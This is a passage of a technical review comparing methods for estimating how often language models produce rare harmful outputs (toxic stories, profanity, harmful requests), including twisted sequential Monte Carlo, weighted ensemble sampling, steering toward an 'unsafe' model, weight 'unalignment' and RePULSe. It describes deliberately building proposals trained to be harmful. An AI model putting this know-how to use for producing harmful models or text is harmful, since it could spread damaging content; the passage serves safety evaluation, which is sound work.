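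| Method | Toxic stories, KL(q ‖ σ) | Toxic stories, KL(σ ‖ q) | Reviews, KL(q ‖ σ) | Reviews, KL(σ ‖ q) | Infilling, KL(q ‖ σ) | Infilling, KL(σ ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
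| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

The ranking of methods is fairly reliable even if the estimate of log Z is slightly off, because they used one common value for all methods on the first two tasks, and an error would shift every score in a column by the same amount. Collecting the 2,000 exact samples of toxic stories for the evaluation took several hours, which they acknowledge would be impractical in most real settings.

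CTL was clearly best on reviews. On toxic stories, PPO did best in the direction that it minimises in training and CTL did best in the other, but CTL's lead over DPG was only 0.05, about the size of the error margins. On infilling, DPG beat every other method in both directions. For the ending "others and make them feel safe", the CTL proposal's text stopped at "Mia liked to", while DPG's ended with "Mia loved to help". CTL had exact positive samples in this task but still had to approximate its negative ones. Because it needed several negatives for each ending, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 25 endings at a time and the other methods on 100, which kept the batch size equal.

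They conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact target samples are available and CTL when the positive samples are approximate. One of their own comparisons weakens the case for CTL, because DPG did better there with approximate samples too. They retrained several methods on toxic stories, using fewer samples so that slow rejection sampling could supply enough exact ones. Replacing approximate samples with exact ones cut DPG's KL(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 and CTL's from 3.22 to 2.68. CTL's small advantage in the table appeared only after longer training.

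A result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) converts scores such as 1 or 9 into numbers of draws. In a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about exp(KL(σ ‖ q)) draws for an accurate estimate. For direct sampling of a yes-or-no event this is 1/Z, as expected. For CTL on toxic stories it is about 3. On infilling it is about 130 for DPG, 7,000 for CTL and over a million for PPO, but these figures use scores averaged over many endings, and harder endings would need more. The rule can hold even when the estimator's variance is infinite, because the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, enormous ones (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026). Beyond that number of draws, the proven bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many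 draws.

### How many particles are enough

That rule covers importance sampling without resampling. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for sequential Monte Carlo that draws its tokens from the base model and resamples after each one. With K particles and outputs of T tokens (N and H in their notation), the error is at most

√(T²·C_act·(C_χ² + 1) / K).

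The error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and σ give to the same set of outputs. C_act caps the factor by which one more token can multiply ψ⋆, the true chance of the event. C_χ² measures how wrong the twists are by capping the χ² divergence from the true marginal σ(s1:t) to the twisted target π_t at every length t. This divergence is the average of σ/π_t over samples from σ, minus 1, and it is zero when the twists are perfect.

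The proof also shows that the same expression bounds the average relative error of the estimate of Z. Unlike Markov's inequality, this bound also covers underestimates. But using it requires knowing C_act and C_χ², and both depend on the true twists, which are unknown for a rare event.

The event's rarity affects the error bound through C_act. Along any text that ends in the event, ψ⋆ rises from Z to 1, so the factors for the individual tokens multiply to 1/Z. For an event of probability 10⁻⁵ in a ten-token output, at least one token must raise the chance by a factor of about 3.2 or more, and a single token could raise it by far more. In the A/B example, the chance after A is 0.0001, and the second token can raise it to 1, so C_act is 10,000. Even with perfect twists, the formula then requires four million particles to guarantee an error below 0.1. Direct sampling finds this event about once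 in 910 draws, so the guarantee is very loose here. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version in which rare violations of the caps add only a small amount to the error. Their other remedy is to draw tokens approximately from the twist-induced proposal, which reduces the factor corresponding to C_act to nearly 1 if the twists are accurate.

When tokens come from the base model, the number of particles needed unavoidably depends on the length of the text. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which every token is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each 1 doubles the potential, so two thirds of the tokens in the target are 1s on average. With perfect twists and K particles, the sampler's probability of producing a 1 is too low by at least 0.15/K for large K, because it divides the weights by a total that varies from step to step. This bias accumulates over the text, and keeping it below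 the natural variation in the number of 1s takes on the order of √T particles for a text of T tokens. The twist-induced proposal with perfect twists would need only one. With imperfect twists, even ones always within a constant factor of the truth, no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length if the method ignores later twist values when choosing its particles.

To test whether twist accuracy matters in practice, Golowich and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with one prompt as the base and with another prompt as the target. This let them sample the target exactly. The perfect twist is then a ratio of two computable probabilities, and they could distort it by known amounts. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the KL divergence from the true marginals to the twisted targets predicted the sampling error well. The χ² divergences were much larger than the number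 of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these runs, even though the sampler used its twists effectively.

Twist accuracy did not predict success on mathematics problems. The event was a correct answer, and the twist was a separately trained 7-billion-parameter model that scores partial solutions. Sequential Monte Carlo solved most problems at least as often as picking the best of 32 independent answers. But when Golowich and colleagues varied the sharpness of the scores on ten problems, less accurate twists often produced correct answers more often. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct ones. This loss doesn't matter when one correct answer is enough, but an estimate of Z has to account for all correct solutions.

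## Rarer events, larger models and competing methods

The most common failure in training twists for a rare yes-or-no event is that the batches contain no instance of it. At the start of CTL, when samples come roughly from the base model, about 99 in 100 batches of 1,000 outputs will contain no instance of an event with probability 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happened in their 2025 work on bad outputs. In limited tests, a yes-or-no potential for rewards below a threshold worked worse than the graded potential exp(−βr), which provides a signal even when no sample's reward falls below the threshold.

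### Getting the first examples

A graded potential gives near misses a nonzero value, but that value can be tiny. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used TinyStories-33M again, with the classifier's probability of toxicity raised to the power β = 10 as the potential. A story that the classifier rates 90% likely to be toxic has a potential of 0.35, while one rated 50% has a potential of 0.001. Rejection sampling accepted 0.06% of the base model's stories, compared with 0.99% for β = 1, and a small twist network trained with CTL performed poorly.

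Their remedy moves the base model toward the target in rounds. They call it self-distillation because the model learns from its own samples.

1. Train twists for the original base model with CTL.
2. Run twisted sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tune the base model on the resulting texts.
3. Train new twists for the fine-tuned model, then return to step 2.

Changing the base model would normally change the target too. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues adjust the potential. If p_m is the model after m rounds, the new potential is

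φ_m(s) = p0(s)·φ(s) / p_m(s).

The product p_m·φ_m is still p0·φ, so σ and Z stay the same.

With each round, the samples came closer to exact target samples in toxicity and diversity, and the method needed fewer particles. The KL divergence from σ to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two. The method also did better than two standard ways of fine-tuning the model directly.

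But the paper's figures imply that the untouched base model has a smaller divergence. The base model's divergence is the average of log φ over target samples, minus log Z. Z is the acceptance rate of 0.06%, so −log Z is about 7.4. Exact target samples have an average toxicity of 0.913, so the average of log φ is at most 10·log 0.913, or about −0.9, and the divergence is at most about 6.5. By this measure, all three learned proposals cover the target less well than direct sampling, presumably because they produce some kinds of toxic story very often and others too rarely. This may be acceptable for someone who wants toxic examples, but it would be a problem for estimating Z. Kim and colleagues did not test the proposals for that use.

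Another remedy is to start with an easier event. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains CTL on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. Suppose a tenth of the base model's stories pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on up to a fifth threshold that defines a 10⁻⁵ event. A batch of 1,000 stories contains about 100 that pass the first threshold. Once the twists reliably produce such stories, about a tenth of their output passes the second, so training never requires finding one story in 100,000. However, moderately toxic stories may differ in kind from extremely toxic ones, in which case the early rounds would steer the sampler away from the extremely toxic ones.

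This approach also needs a score that rises as outputs get closer to the event. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of interest have no such score. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Their benchmark therefore gives every method only yes-or-no labels, which rules out the multilevel method but not CTL. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. A simple text search can detect the behaviours, such as using a profane word.

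The baseline collects examples by rejection sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. None of the earlier training methods, including CTL, was more efficient than this baseline. With the same compute, almost all of them ended up further from the target, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. Most of the bad scores came from failed runs on the rarest tasks, where training found few examples. The benchmark allows only about two passes through the model per response, so it tests CTL's proposal without many particles.

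The baseline also takes a lot of compute. For a profanity task with probability 5.6×10⁻⁵, it used 3.7 million passes through the model, nearly all of them to find examples for fine-tuning. That many direct samples contain about 200 instances, enough to estimate the probability to within about 7%, so anyone who needs only the probability can skip the fine-tuning.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Physicists developed weighted ensemble sampling in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It has no twists or proposal to train. The algorithm starts with N particles, each with weight 1/N, and repeats three steps.

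1. **Extend.** The base model continues every particle to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The algorithm sorts the partial outputs into bins of similar ones.
3. **Reallocate.** Each occupied bin gets about the same number of particles, drawn from those already in it. They share the bin's total weight equally.

The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that show the event.

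In the A/B model of the previous two sections, the event follows A with probability 0.0001 and B with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 particles, about 10 start with B. If A and B have separate bins, each bin gets 500 particles, so each particle in A's bin weighs about 0.002 and each one in B's bin weighs 0.00002. After the second token, about 50 of B's particles show the event and together add 0.001 to the estimate. In about one run in 20, one of A's particles also shows it and adds 0.002. The estimate averages 0.001099, the correct probability, and its variance is about 3.5 times smaller than with 1,000 direct samples.

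The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because reallocation preserves each bin's total weight. The choice affects only the variance, and Liu and colleagues show that the variance is smaller when the partial outputs in a bin have similar chances of leading to the event. Bins only have to separate high chances from low ones, whereas a twist function has to estimate the chances, at least relative to one another. But every token comes from the base model, so the method can't copy a promising opening that no particle has drawn.

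A classifier's score for a few words is a weak predictor of how the text will end. Liu and colleagues therefore form the early bins by clustering the language model's internal representations of the partial outputs, which may already contain information about what will follow. They switch to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint. Unlike a version that uses only the score, this hybrid requires access to the model's internals.

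### How the methods compare

Liu and colleagues compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the method of Angell and colleagues, which uses importance sampling from an unsafe version of the model. They left out the adaptive multilevel method, although four of the five also wrote the paper on that method. The first test used TinyStories-33M, the same 99% toxicity threshold as in 2024, and a prompt that gives the event a probability of about 1.24×10⁻⁵. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples, and they reported results over 40 random seeds.

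| Method | Mean ± spread (×10⁻⁵) | Runs returning zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 ± 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 ± 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4 (all tokens), then score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
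| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 (latest token), then score | 1.19 ± 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |

An efficiency of 2 means that direct sampling would need twice as many outputs for the same variance. Liu and colleagues report efficiency only for the weighted ensemble. Treating the spreads as standard deviations across runs reproduces their figures, and the same formula gives efficiencies of 0.47 and 0.63 for the other two methods.

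The means give almost no evidence about which method is better. The reference value comes from 1,048,576 direct samples, of which only 13 showed the event, so its standard error is about 28%. The average of 40 twisted runs has a standard error of about half the true probability. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo's mean is 10.5% from the reference and the best weighted ensemble's is within a few percent, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

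The spreads are more informative. Direct sampling with 14,336 outputs would have a standard deviation of 2.9×10⁻⁵, less than twisted sequential Monte Carlo's 4.31×10⁻⁵. It would also return zero in about 84% of runs, whereas the twisted sampler did so in 12.5%. The twisted sampler's larger spread must therefore come from occasional large overestimates. For non-negative estimates with this mean and spread, at least one run must have returned more than 1.4×10⁻⁴, over ten times the reference. A few such runs largely determine the spread, so the efficiency of 0.47 is uncertain.

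The twisted sampler also used 10,240 of its 14,336 samples for training, which left 4,096 for the estimate. If we count only those 4,096, its efficiency rises to about 1.6, which is the relevant figure for someone who will reuse the same twists many times. The best weighted ensemble was still more efficient and needed no training. But the table includes hybrid versions with efficiencies of 2.16 and 1.01, and a user would have to choose between them without knowing the true probability. Across their tests, Liu and colleagues found the average representation from the model's final layer comparatively reliable.

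The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run and five seeds. The last column gives the standard deviation that direct sampling would have with the same number of samples.

| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble, hybrid | Spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18 ± 0.54% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 0.50% |
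| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79 ± 0.42% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.16% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo failed here. Only 1.56%, 1.17% and 0% of its samples were harmful, a lower rate than the base model's without guidance, so training had made things worse. However, the method had only 1,024 samples for both training and estimation, compared with about five million for training alone in the 2024 toxicity test. This result shows that twists are a bad choice on a small budget, but not how well they would work on an 8-billion-parameter model with proper training.

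The weighted ensemble's advantage over direct sampling is also limited in this test. These events are common enough for direct sampling to work, and in the first two categories direct sampling would have been about as precise or better. The weighted ensemble appears to have a clear advantage only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, and five runs give only a rough measure of spread. Xun and colleagues tested models of 27 and 31 billion parameters only with methods that need no training, because training at that size was too expensive.

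Liu and colleagues also consider widening the definition of the event after the run. They prove that the ideal proposal for the original event gives zero probability to outputs that only the new definition includes, so reweighting its samples can't account for them. This result doesn't strictly apply to learned twists, which are exponentials of a network's output and so never exactly zero. The estimate can still be unbiased because the new outputs remain possible, but the new outputs may be so rare in the samples that most runs miss them.

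Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the event's probability from 4.39×10⁻⁵ to 2.89×10⁻⁴. The estimate from the reused twisted samples was 1.13×10⁻⁴, which is 61% too low, while the estimates from the hybrid weighted ensembles were within about 2% of the correct value. Training the twists for the lower threshold from the start would reduce this error. About 15% of the stories that pass the lower threshold also pass the original one, so the sampler would still produce many stories that pass both.

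### Other estimators for a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues create their unsafe model by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. Their estimates matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they estimated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Direct sampling would have about a 5% chance of finding even one instance in 500 draws. In Xun and colleagues' benchmark, whether steering failed depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. Angell and colleagues also blend the steered model's next-token predictions with the original model's for the first few tokens, then use the original model alone for the rest. In the benchmark, this brought the samples closer to the target for every method Xun and colleagues tried it on.

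In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use path sampling, a technique from physics, to generate new texts by modifying existing ones. They sample from several versions of the model's distribution, each biased toward the event to a different degree, and combine the samples into an estimate for the original model. Their experiments used the TinyStories model and events such as unusual readability scores. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights until the event becomes common, then use the altered model as the proposal for importance sampling.

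*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mixes the predictions of the model under study with those of a second model and extrapolates. It reports needing 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling on Qwen 3 4B. One objection in the discussion is that the two models may misbehave in different ways. If the original model's insults are mostly "buffoon" and the second model's are mostly "numbskull", mixing in more of the second model makes only "numbskull" more likely, and the extrapolation can greatly underestimate the probability of insults. An importance-sampling proposal can miss "buffoon" in the same way, but its estimate is still unbiased.

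### What the samples are for

Correct solutions to hard mathematics problems can also be rare outputs. A common way to find them is to generate many solutions and have a second model, called a verifier, judge them. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that this takes many samples and that training a verifier often requires costly labels for individual steps. If the event is a correct final answer, the optimal twist is the probability that the model will complete a partial solution correctly. A network can in principle learn this probability from finished answers alone, and resampling can then drop a bad solution partway through.

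Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper uses samples of bad outputs to make a model produce fewer of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad output directly only when the model happens to generate it, so progress slows as bad outputs become rarer. Their method, RePULSe, adds a second term to the loss. For a model p_θ with parameters θ, it minimises

−(average reward over p_θ) + α·(average of log p_θ(s) over σ_θ), where σ_θ(s) ∝ p_θ(s)·exp(−βr(s)).

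The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the probability of samples from σ_θ, the current model's output distribution reweighted toward low reward, and α sets the strength of this term. These samples are held fixed when computing the gradient. They come from the learned proposal described earlier, which is trained alongside the model and must adapt as σ_θ changes.

In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let Zhao and colleagues compute the exact total probability of a list of bad words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level at almost the same average reward.

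They then trained a 135-million-parameter model to write up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model to write up to 100. An output counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a strict threshold. Drawing samples from the proposal used half of the sampling budget, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the model as the alternatives. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward (minus a penalty for moving away from the original model) and the frequency of bad outputs. For the smaller model, however, this was true only where bad outputs were relatively infrequent. RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated jailbreak, but that test used only ten prompts.

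These results do not extend to very rare events. Zhao and colleagues measured the frequency of bad outputs by direct sampling. They drew 10,000 answers from each trained copy of the larger model, which is too few to measure frequencies much below one in 10,000. They also used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so a bad output that it scored highly would not be counted as bad.

The advantage also depended on training the models nearly to convergence. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake the baselines given enough computation. They also expect exploration to be harder with better-trained models, because those models rarely produce bad outputs for the proposal to learn from.

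They acknowledge that the proposal is "explicitly trained to be harmful", and that a capable one could do serious damage if someone released, stole or misused it. They argue that the method creates little new risk, because anyone can already train a harmful model by reversing the sign of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. That reasonably defends publishing the method, but a developer who used it on a capable model would still have a second, harmful model to protect. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this risk because it produces harmful texts but no new model.
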